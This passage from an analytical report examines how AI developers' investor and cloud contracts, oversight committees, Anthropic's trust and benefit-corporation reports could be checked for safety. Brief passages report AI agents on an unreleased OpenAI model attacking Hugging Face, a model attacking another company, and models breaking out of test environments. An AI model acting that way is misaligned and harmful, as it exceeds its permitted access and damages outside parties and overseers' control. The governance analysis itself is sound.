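The other is a public offering. Once OpenAI has filed confidentially, it can notify Amazon, which then has four weeks from the notice or five business days from the public version of the filing, whichever is later, to buy the shares. Amazon receives preferred stock if it buys before the offering and common stock if it buys afterwards. The commitment expires on 31 December 2028. OpenAI has since filed confidentially, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said it would not go public in 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing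 shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports. A later offering also delays this route to the money. Unless Amazon has already bought its shares, OpenAI would have a growing reason to go public in time as the expiry date approaches.

Journalists at The Verge and elsewhere speculated that the hidden milestone might be AGI. Altman said, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which Bishop treats as a sign that it is not. But Altman was ruling out deals that end at AGI, and the hidden milestone triggers a payment from Amazon. His remark therefore doesn't exclude AGI as the milestone, although nothing in the published terms suggests that it is.

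The type of milestone matters more for safety than the exact figure. A revenue target would put general pressure on OpenAI to sell more. If the milestone were the launch of a particular model, one decision by OpenAI's leadership could bring in $35 billion within a week, and an assessor would need to know whether the people who judged that model's safeguards knew the money depended on its launch. OpenAI and Amazon could disclose the type without the figure.

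Amazon also blacked out the events that could end its commitment, the definition of a material breach and the conditions for buying the additional shares. The $35 billion commitment ends if the companies' Joint Collaboration Agreement ends, but that agreement is unpublished, so Bishop cannot tell what would end it. OpenAI has promised to develop customised models for Amazon's products. If Amazon could cancel the collaboration because a model was late, a delay for safety tests might put the whole $35 billion at risk. The agreement may well allow for such delays, and publishing one sentence of it would be enough to show whether it does.

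### What companies may black out

A company that sells shares to the public must file certain contracts with the SEC as exhibits. Item 601(b)(10)(iv) of Regulation S-K, the SEC's disclosure rules, allows the company to black out information that it treats as private or confidential and that is not material (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

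The company makes this judgement itself when it files, but SEC staff can ask for the full text and the company's reasons for the redactions. The company must mark each omission, so readers can see where text is missing and often guess its subject from the words around it.

The rule's main weakness for safety purposes is its focus on protecting investors. A clause letting one customer use a model two weeks before testing ends might not affect a company's share price, and the company could then lawfully black it out. The rule also covers only contracts that a company has to file. These are generally material contracts outside the ordinary course of business, plus some ordinary ones on which the business substantially depends. A company would rarely have to file a side letter with a single customer.

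### Anthropic's investor and cloud agreements

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, made many of its private contracts public. Rijo counts 33 exhibits, including an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with AWS, Google and the chip company Broadcom, a chip lease, a credit agreement and a stockholders' agreement. Anthropic also filed its Long-Term Benefit Trust agreement.

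Some of these documents had been secret until then. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 7 October, loops (2026) described the investors' rights agreement as non-public and guessed that it gave some powers to the director the preferred stockholders elect. Anyone can now check that guess against the filed text.

The same post describes an arrangement that worked much like a side letter. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61 per cent of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director. The certificate did not list those decisions, which were listed instead in what loops calls "a secret agreement". The public could therefore see that one investor-elected director had a special power, but not what it covered. It may have covered only routine investor protections, such as a say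 over new classes of stock. If it had covered model releases or safety spending, Anthropic's public account of who controlled the company would have been seriously incomplete.

#### Rights over the company's decisions

Anthropic's largest partners have weak formal rights. Its strategic partners mainly hold Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, reports that Google and Amazon both hold it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon also has no board seat and no board observer. These terms are good evidence that Amazon cannot order Anthropic to release a model or vote down a decision to delay one.

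Partners can still influence Anthropic through funding. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Amazon might invest up to another $20 billion. According to the S-1, Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each dependent on Anthropic reaching a set amount of computing capacity. Google's funding depends on revenue targets. Rijo reports that Anthropic redacted the targets and the units of capacity, but readers can still see the type of each milestone, which Amazon's filings on OpenAI do not reveal.

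A revenue target could discourage caution. Anthropic, for instance, expected to lose customers over its data-retention rule, and a company close to a revenue target would find that sort of rule harder to keep. The pressure is probably modest at present. Anthropic held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, so one instalment from Amazon would add less than 4 per cent. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) also reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock alongside the public offering, which reduced the conditional funding that Anthropic could still request from $20 billion to $10 billion.

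Anthropic's need for computing power gives partners more influence than these instalments do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that the company has committed to spending at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic paused training for safety reasons, it would still have to pay. The pause might cost less than it appears, because Anthropic says customers want more computing power than it has, so it could use idle training chips to serve them. Pausing sales would cost much more than pausing training.

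The suppliers have their own financial interests. Broadcom, for example, leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of cash rent, and bought about $1 billion of stock in November. The notes normally carry 9 per cent interest, but those issued during a contractual "Breach Period" carry 13 per cent. An assessor should check whether any step Anthropic might take for safety, such as giving up capacity it no longer wanted, could start a Breach Period.

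Anthropic acknowledges the problem in general terms. In a confidential draft of its prospectus, it warned that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and reduce its access to computing power, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The public S-1 adds that the cloud companies can see its pricing and commercial terms. They also compete with Anthropic and could favour their own models. A cloud company that wanted an earlier launch would not need a side letter. It could ask for one in a meeting about next year's chips, and the only evidence of the request would be emails or the memories of those present.

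Rijo mentions no cloud-services contract among the exhibits, even though the three commitments total about $269 billion. Readers therefore seem to have only Anthropic's summary of these contracts. NDTV Profit, citing that summary, reports that Anthropic can cancel the Amazon commitment only if Amazon materially breaches it. An assessor would also need the clauses on security, each party's access to unreleased models, and what happens if a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons.

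### Contracts that the filings miss

Comparing both parties' filings can reveal relationships that one of them leaves out. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. Of 18 relationships, both sides named four, only Anthropic named eight, only the partner named four, and neither named the remaining two.

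Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, disclosed a contract under which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. Anthropic may have considered the contract too small to name, since it is about 1.5 per cent of the roughly $800 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates Anthropic has committed in total. The omission still shows that a prospectus is not a complete list of a developer's partners. Comparing filings also can't reveal a contract between two private companies, since neither of them files anything.

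A defence or intelligence agency may want to use a model in ways that the developer's public policy forbids, and its contract could include an exception. In the United States, anyone can ask a federal agency for its copy of a contract under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold classified passages and a company's confidential commercial information, so the request may produce little more than the date, the parties and the price. An assessor with access to the developer should ask for each exception, the name of the person who approved it and any tests of the model for the use it permits.

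No publicly known side letter appears to let an investor or customer override a developer's safety framework. The Microsoft clause concerned commercial rights, and the published terms of the Amazon and Anthropic agreements concern money, shares and computing capacity. Companies keep nearly all their commercial contracts private, so secrecy is not evidence that such a letter exists.

### The case for confidentiality, and what a short disclosure would settle

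Companies have good commercial reasons to keep contracts private. If Broadcom's price for a set of chips became public, its other customers would demand the same price and its competitors would know what price to undercut. A developer that published a discount for one bank would soon have to offer it to other banks. Contracts can also describe where data centres are and how companies protect them. The other party usually has a right to confidentiality too, so a developer may be unable to publish a contract even if it wants to.

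These reasons mostly concern prices, quantities and technical details. A developer could keep those confidential and still publish a list of its important agreements. For each agreement, the list could give the other party, the date, the kinds of rights it grants and whether it overrides another document. If the other party's name is sensitive, the list could use a description such as "a large cloud customer" instead.

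Such a list, if complete, would show whether anyone outside the company has observer rights, early access or a payment that depends on a release. To test whether it is complete, an assessor could choose several large customers at random, ask them in confidence what they had signed, and check whether those agreements are on the list.

A developer could go further by having a named officer certify that no agreement overrides its safety framework. At Anthropic, this could be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who already reviews major contracts. The certificate would make one person answerable for the claim. Giving investors a false certificate could also expose both the company and the officer to legal action.

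The certificate would need careful wording, because frameworks leave executives so much discretion that a contract can influence a decision without overriding the framework. In the invented example, an officer could have truthfully certified that no agreement overrode the framework, because the executive had authority to allow the late monitoring. A more useful certificate would state that no payment, deadline or right of access depends on when the company releases a model or how a safety review turns out, and would list every exception.

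## Records of the boards and committees that can stop a release

A contract that rewards an early launch does less harm if someone with no stake in it can stop the launch. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit's board has that power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power, since it elects most of the company's directors. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether either body makes real use of its position, because a committee that studied every release closely and approved them all would have the same public record as one that approved them all without review.

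### The papers that show oversight at work

Minutes of board and committee meetings tend to give the subject and outcome of a discussion but little of what people said, because company lawyers usually write or edit them knowing that a court may one day read them. The briefing pack is more useful because it shows what information members had been given when they decided. An assessor can compare it with the underlying test memos to see what executives left out. The date members received the pack also matters, since few people can absorb two hundred pages the night before a vote.

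Directors of a Delaware company can also act without meeting if they all sign a written consent. This is an ordinary way to set up a committee or define its powers. It would be a poor way to judge a dangerous model, because signing requires no discussion and a consent that must be unanimous cannot record a dissenting vote. At a meeting, a split vote is good evidence that members thought for themselves. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence either way, because members may have settled their disagreements beforehand.

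Requests for more data may be the best sign of careful review, because a member has to read the pack to notice what is missing. In the invented example, a member could have discovered the three-week delay with one email asking when account monitoring would start.

Staff lists and budgets show whether board and committee members could regularly question the company's claims. Part-time directors without staff depend on what the company sends them. With two analysts and some money for an outside tester, they could check a claim they doubted.

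A committee may also influence releases in ways its own records don't show, if executives hold back releases they expect it to reject. Evidence of this would be in the executives' emails and draft launch plans. If there is none there either, nobody can tell a committee that deters bad releases from one that has no effect.

### What OpenAI promised California

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, OpenAI made promises about the new structure and the attorney general agreed not to object. Delaware's attorney general obtained largely similar promises. The table lists the promises that bear most on safety decisions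 and the records that could show whether OpenAI keeps them.

| MOU paragraph | Promise | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | On safety and security, directors consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests | Minutes and briefing packs that give reasons |
| 9 | A contract gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's safety and security actions | The contract, and a dated approval for each action it covers |
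| 10 | The SSC's chair is not a PBC director but may attend all PBC board and committee meetings, and receives the board's regular papers and anything else it gets on safety | Attendance lists and a log of papers sent |
| 11 | The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds | The SSC's formal requests and the company's replies |
| 13 | The PBC gives the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs | Requests for staff, budgets and staff lists |
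| 14 | Within a year, a second director besides the SSC's chair serves only on the nonprofit's board | The lists of directors |

Paragraph 8 is stricter than the ordinary balancing duty of a PBC's directors. Minutes that justified a launch by the profit it would bring investors would be evidence of a breach.

OpenAI defines its mission broadly, as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could therefore sincerely argue that revenue now pays for safety research later, or that a delay would hand the lead to a less careful rival. The directors' briefing pack may reveal more than the minutes, since a sales forecast in it would suggest that someone thought the directors would want one.

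The rule's wording covers directors, but under OpenAI's framework executives decide on releases. Sam Altman is both a director and the chief executive. The MOU does not make clear whether he may consider stockholders' interests when he approves a model as chief executive, before the matter reaches a board.

The powers described in paragraphs 9 and 11 should produce different records. If the SSC has a right of approval, the company must wait for its agreement, so every release should leave a dated approval. With only a power to halt, a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, so a year without objections leaves no record to inspect. OpenAI promised both powers, but the word "effective" makes the approval right less certain because it could describe an informal practice of waiting until the committee is satisfied.

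The chair's access under paragraph 10 is wide but depends on what the PBC's board receives. During the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, on-call staff advised that a test did not need to stop. If nobody sent that advice to the PBC's board, the chair would not have received it under paragraph 10 and would have had to know enough to ask for it. The power to halt releases would not have helped either, since most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. The SSC's wider power to require "mitigation measures" could have helped, but only if the committee had heard about the problem in time.

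The attorney general receives some records that the public does not. OpenAI must promptly send the office the SSC contract and any material amendments, and the nonprofit must notify the office before making material changes to the committee's authority. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet with officials every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Not For Private Gain found no public information about how often these meetings happen or what they cover.

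### The contract and the written consent

Two documents define the SSC's powers more exactly than the MOU does: the contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, and a unanimous written consent of 15 September 2024 in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. Neither was public when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026, and neither appears to have become public by mid-November.

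The missing text matters because the MOU quotes only one phrase from the consent, about "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI in developing and deploying models. A committee that reviews processes might approve a new testing procedure without approving any model. The MOU also provides for a right to approve "actions relating to safety and security as described above", which could cover changes to those processes or every major release. Under the MOU, this right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, but outsiders don't know what that practice was.

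The critics' reading has become more cautious. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain wrote that the nonprofit had approval rights over safety and security decisions, including the power to halt a release. Ten months later, the group wrote that it did not know what approval rights the SSC had in practice, because OpenAI had not explained how it interprets "safety and security". It wants to know, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

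OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing a few clauses. It might need to remove confidential details, but a definition of "safety and security" would be of little use to an attacker or a competitor. The contract may also become public through the company's planned share offering. Anthropic filed its trust agreement with its registration statement, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that a committee's right to block its products is unimportant to investors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive such an offering.

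### Evidence that the SSC has acted

The best public evidence comes from Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, who testified on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked for information or data before its final review on many other occasions, which also delayed models, and that he had met no pushback.

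This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and it shows that the committee has used its authority. It does not identify the models, the reasons or the length of the delays. Requests for a few extra days would be routine, but requests for three months would show that the committee could seriously disrupt the company's plans. Kolter also spoke of requesting a delay, so it is unclear whether the company thought it could refuse.

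The many informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones, because they suggest that members read their papers and found gaps. They would also be easy to miss in an archive, where they would look like slow replies to emails. To measure them, an assessor would need the dates of each question and answer, and the company's planned launch date before and after each exchange.

The testimony came before the Hugging Face attack and the dispute over Astra, so it can't show what the committee did about either. OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing its investigation of the attack. An SSC document from September 2026 would show whether the committee asked OpenAI to drop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, approved OpenAI's decision to drop it, or was only told about it.

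#### Staff and information

Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Kolter confirmed at the trial that the nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier, and the announced hires work on grants and general operations. The SSC therefore had no full-time nonprofit employee to help it for about the first five months after the restructuring, so its part-time members must have relied on their own reading, on outside advisers or on employees of the company they oversee.

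Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The critics consider this a worrying sign of how OpenAI's leaders regard the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. It may matter less than they think, because Taylor was answering a question about research, and a committee can oversee tests without doing research itself. But it would still need someone to check the summaries it receives.

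Under the MOU, the nonprofit's board decides when the two organisations can't agree on what support the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the nonprofit were short of staff, critics could therefore ask whether it had ever requested any. The agreement that covers this support is not public, so outsiders don't know what the PBC has supplied. The most useful disclosure would be how many people and how much money the PBC provides each year, so that critics could compare the figures over time.

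#### Directors who serve on both boards

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the two boards had the same members at the restructuring, except for Kolter, and judges that the nonprofit's directors largely deferred to Altman. When OpenAI announced the SSC's new form in 2024, the committee's members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The last three now sit on both boards, so if the committee's membership has not changed, Kolter is its only member without duties to the PBC.

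Dual directors have some advantages. They know the company's plans, and paragraph 8 forbids them to consider stockholders' interests on safety matters in either role. In practice, though, a director may work on a financing round that depends on a launch and decide the same day whether the model is safe enough, and the law can't ensure that the financing doesn't influence that decision.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, only to the nonprofit's board. This addressed one complaint in that month's review by Not For Private Gain, that OpenAI still lacked a second nonprofit-only director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the MOU, calls the appointment the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both boards. That description is numerically fair, but OpenAI met the requirement about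 six weeks early and chose someone able to question a technical briefing.

The appointment may not have changed what the nonprofit's board sees. The MOU gives the right to attend PBC meetings to the SSC's chair, not to every nonprofit-only director, and it does not require the second such director to join the committee. Christiano may have received wider access under another arrangement. The distribution list for the PBC's board papers would show whether he did.

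Boards also need to record directors' private interests. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors before Christiano's appointment as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. *OpenAI Report Card*, drawing on documents disclosed in *Musk v. Altman*, reports that Altman and D'Angelo hold equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the MOU. This doesn't show that either man put his investment first, but the minutes of any safety decision that affected how many chips OpenAI needed should show who declared an interest and who left the room.

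### What OpenAI's board knew in 2023

On 17 November 2023, an earlier OpenAI board used its greatest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The dispute is relevant to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because it concerned whether directors could trust the information they received.

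Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote the main memo behind the dismissal and sent its 52 pages to three independent directors. In it, he accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. When lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned him under oath in October 2025, he said he had used email that disappears after reading because he feared a leak, and that most of the memo's screenshots had come from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

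That accusation concerns how Altman managed people and doesn't establish that he concealed a safety finding. The memo also presents only one side, and Sutskever assembled it largely from material another executive supplied. Its strength is the messages it includes from the time, which an investigator can check against the originals. A board that receives such a memo should look for the full conversations and ask the participants for their accounts before it acts.

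Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey later reported that Altman had told the board that a joint safety panel of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4, and that Toner had asked for the evidence and found that the panel had approved only one.

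If Hagey's account is right, a single request for paperwork exposed an error that the minutes would otherwise have recorded as fact. The account doesn't show whether Altman deliberately misled the board or misunderstood what the panel had decided. The panel's dated approvals could settle what it approved, and emails from before the meeting might show what Altman believed.

OpenAI bases its answer on a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. It also found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor cited these findings when he replied to Toner.

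The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because WilmerHale's conclusion is about why the directors dismissed Altman, while Toner's complaint is about whether they had received accurate information. A board could lose trust in a chief executive partly because of what he told it about safety procedures, even if it had no objection to a particular product. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators examined the three GPT-4 approvals or what they concluded about them.

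The MOU's arrangements would help with part of this problem. Kolter attends PBC board meetings and receives the board's papers, so he shouldn't learn of a major launch from social media. But those papers could be inaccurate, so the SSC would need to see original approvals and test reports from time to time, not only executives' accounts of them.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic divides control between its trust and its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's Class T stock generally lets it elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised board. The seven founders jointly hold, through their own company, a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither class entitles its holder to any of Anthropic's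 profits.

A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore win any ordinary stockholder vote, even if every other stockholder opposes them, but they can't use that vote to remove a Class T director.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, because its power works through the membership of the board. To stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, trustees would likewise have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, which could take longer than the time left before the launch. They have a more immediate check on risk reports that rely heavily on marginal risk, because those reports need their approval.

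Anthropic's directors have a PBC's ordinary balancing duty, which also covers the interests of people the company materially affects. Board minutes that show directors weighing stockholders' lost profits against a safety risk would suggest a breach of paragraph 8 at OpenAI, but at Anthropic they could show directors doing what the law requires. An assessor comparing the two companies' board papers should not treat every mention of money as equally damaging.

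#### Changing or overriding the trust

The trust protects safety only as long as others can't easily take away its powers. Anthropic's earlier charter made that difficult. According to an automated check of its text in Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an amendment affecting the trust needed either 85 per cent of the voting power or a second route that required the support of 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock. The charter that Anthropic adopted for its public offering may have replaced these thresholds.

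Under the new structure, thezvi concludes, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. Thezvi describes these shares as almost entirely proportional to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. On this reading, outside investors can't remove the trust's powers on their own, which protects it against a campaign for faster profits. The founders and employees, who build the models and own much of the company, could override it together.

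Those people may care more about safety than outside investors do, and requiring employees' agreement is a real check on the founders. But in a safety dispute, everyone inside the company could oppose the trustees, for instance if the trustees wanted to hold back a model that staff believed in. A private warning of a vote to override the trust could be enough to change the trustees' minds, and it would leave much less evidence than a formal vote, which would be hard to hide. To find signs of such a warning, an investigator would have to look for draft amendments, legal advice on the thresholds, and the trustees' notes.

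The employees' Class E shares expire together with the Class F share. After most of the founders have left and the Class F share has ended, the board will split into three groups of similar size serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms slow hostile takeovers but also make directors less responsive to stockholders. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on.

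#### What the trustees see and what they publish

Under the written rules, the trustees have better access than the SSC in that they receive staff criticism of a risk report without anyone having to request it. However, the criticism normally arrives after the executives have approved the report, which is a disadvantage compared with the SSC. Outsiders can also study the trust's formal powers in more detail than the SSC's, because the trust agreement is public.

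The trust's use of those powers is much less visible. Anthropic names the trustees and announces new ones, such as Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Changes to the board show some of the directors the trust has chosen. The trust's minutes, votes and questions to the company are not public. There is no publicly known case of it removing a director, refusing to approve a risk report or asking for an outside review. The public has more evidence about the SSC's conduct, from Kolter's brief testimony, than about the trust's.

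The trustees may have had no reason to do any of these things, particularly as the current policy dates only from February 2026. Their questions may also have led Anthropic to change reports before anyone needed to refuse one. Without revealing technical secrets, Anthropic could publish each year how many risk reports the trust received, how many questions it asked and whether it sought a review.

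The trustees' expertise affects what they can do with the papers. Anthropic wants the trust to combine knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Christiano, now at OpenAI's nonprofit, was a trustee until April 2024, when he left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. A trustee without a technical background can notice that a conclusion has changed while the evidence has not, but would need technical help to find a flaw in the tests. The trust's budget and list of advisers would therefore be worth seeing.

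Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's charter would show whether it can stop a release or only advise the full board. Unlike OpenAI's SSC, the committee belongs to the company's own board, so its members have the same balancing duty as the other directors.

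### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of the other three developers is known to have a nonprofit, a trust or an independent board committee with an express power to halt an AI model. The safety framework of Google DeepMind, which is part of Alphabet, assigns the review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils. Employees on those councils work for the executives whose launches they review, though the councils may still be strict. Meta's Oversight Board has outside members, but it rules on content on Meta's social networks and does not approve AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds a majority of its shareholder votes.

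xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk runs. The company's recent share offering concentrated power with him, whereas Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven founders, as The Straits Times notes. At Meta and SpaceX, directors who wanted to stop a release would face a chief executive who can outvote the other stockholders. Board papers could still show whether they had received the test results and whether anyone had objected.

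Stockholders of listed companies can create a small public record by putting a proposal to the annual meeting. The Straits Times reports that Meta spent years resisting activists who did this over children's safety, before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject. Zuckerberg's votes can defeat any such proposal at Meta, but public filings still include its text, the board's recommendation against it and the number of votes on each side. A proposal about AI releases would therefore show what the directors were willing to say in writing about how they oversee those releases.

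## What public benefit corporations report about their mission

OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses through public benefit corporations (PBCs), so they have to account for their missions in writing even if no stockholder asks. This disclosure should explain whether the whole company is meeting the commitments in its charter, whereas a test report or an incident log covers one model or one event. However, the directors decide most of its content under the law.

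### What Delaware law requires

Both PBCs are Delaware corporations. Section 366 of the state's corporation law, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least once every two years. The statement must contain:

1. the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of the people the company materially affects;
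2. the standards the board has adopted to measure progress;
3. objective facts, based on those standards, about the company's success in meeting the objectives;
4. an assessment of that success.

If a developer's board set an objective of preventing theft of its models and measured progress by the number of confirmed intrusions, the company would have to report and assess that number. It would not have to report an attack by one of its models on another company if the board had set no objective about such attacks. Section 366 also doesn't require directors to fix their standards before the reporting period begins, so they could choose the measures after seeing the results.

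A Delaware PBC does not have to publish its statement, issue it more often or use an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*, a commentary by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, makes the common error of saying that a PBC must issue an annual benefit report to its shareholders and the public. The error is understandable because some other states require annual public reports and OpenAI has separately promised one. But a Delaware PBC that publishes nothing may have complied with the law by sending its statement only to stockholders.

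The law doesn't require an independent audit either, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* Some PBCs seek certification from B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses social and environmental practices. A developer could presumably earn this certification without anyone testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic has a public benefit report on its website. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the company's disclosures about public benefit describe effort rather than results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, helps explain the complaint. It reports that the workweeks OpenAI documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The increase is substantial,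 and OpenAI published it voluntarily, but the figure doesn't show whether safety's share of research grew or whether newer models are less likely to break out of their test environments.

### Who can sue over the balancing duty

Under the Delaware Code, only stockholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors owe members of the public no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit.

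Listing therefore greatly lowers the threshold for suing. *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports estimates of Anthropic's value as high as $2 trillion. At that price, 2 per cent would be worth $40 billion, or 20,000 times the $2 million alternative. OpenAI is still unlisted. Its nonprofit's stake of about a quarter is worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, so other stockholders would together need about $16 billion of stock, or 2 per cent of the company, to sue.

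Stockholders who met the threshold would still have a difficult case. Directors satisfy their duty if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not normally give a director a conflict of interest. A court would therefore focus more on what the directors knew than on the balance they struck, and their briefing packs would be important evidence.

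This lenient test also protects cautious directors, since a board that gave up a year's revenue to delay a dangerous model could meet it. Anthropic warns investors that its directors might not resolve conflicts in stockholders' favour. CNA adds that a Delaware judge ruled earlier in 2026 that a PBC up for sale need not seek the highest reasonable price. The duty helps directors who want to put safety first more than it helps outsiders who want to force them to.

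The ownership threshold applies to lawsuits over how directors balance competing interests. Delaware's PBC rules set no threshold for a stockholder who only wants the statement due every two years, though courts have decided very few cases about PBCs.

### The annual report that OpenAI promised

OpenAI's MOU with California's attorney general imposes a stricter reporting duty than Delaware law does. Not For Private Gain summarises paragraph 17 as requiring the PBC to issue fully public reports, at least annually, that demonstrate progress towards the mission. The attorney general can therefore object if a report is missing or empty. Under Delaware law, OpenAI's first statement isn't due until late October 2027, two years after it formed the PBC, and need only go to stockholders.

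Paragraph 18 requires private meetings between officials and OpenAI's leaders. Officials can use these meetings to ask about anything the report omits, including details too sensitive to publish, but outsiders have only the report.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta said the concessions ensured that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and that "safety will be prioritized". The PBC's report should offer evidence on both points, though grants would be easier to report. The nonprofit pledged in March 2026 to give away $1 billion over the following year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Those grants matter, but they come from the nonprofit, and under paragraph 17 the PBC is to report on its own actions.

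The first report was due around 28 October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain had found no report in September, and news coverage up to mid-November mentions none. OpenAI may still have kept its promise by publishing a report that attracted no attention. It could also argue that a report on the first year can't be ready on the last day of that year, in which case it could give a publication date.

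The California attorney general has also sued the nonprofit and the PBC over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public. The lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a strong reason to keep any account of the incident short, even though the public most needs a full account now.

#### Eight topics for the first report

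Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the report in September. Because no such report is known, the table compares what is already public on these topics with what OpenAI would need to add. Several topics concern the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

| Topic | Already public | What a full answer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "safety and security" | General wording in the MOU | The clause in the SSC's contract |
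| The SSC's use of its powers | Two formal requests for delay | Models, dates, reasons and outcomes |
| Support for the SSC | No figures | Staff numbers, budget and access to OpenAI's technology |
| What the SSC heard about incidents | Its oversight of the Hugging Face investigation | The date it learned of each earlier warning |
| Directors who serve on both boards | A requirement for annual training | Conflicts that arose and how directors handled them |
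| The "stop-and-assist" promise | The promise itself, in OpenAI's Charter | Whether OpenAI stands by it, and its preparations |
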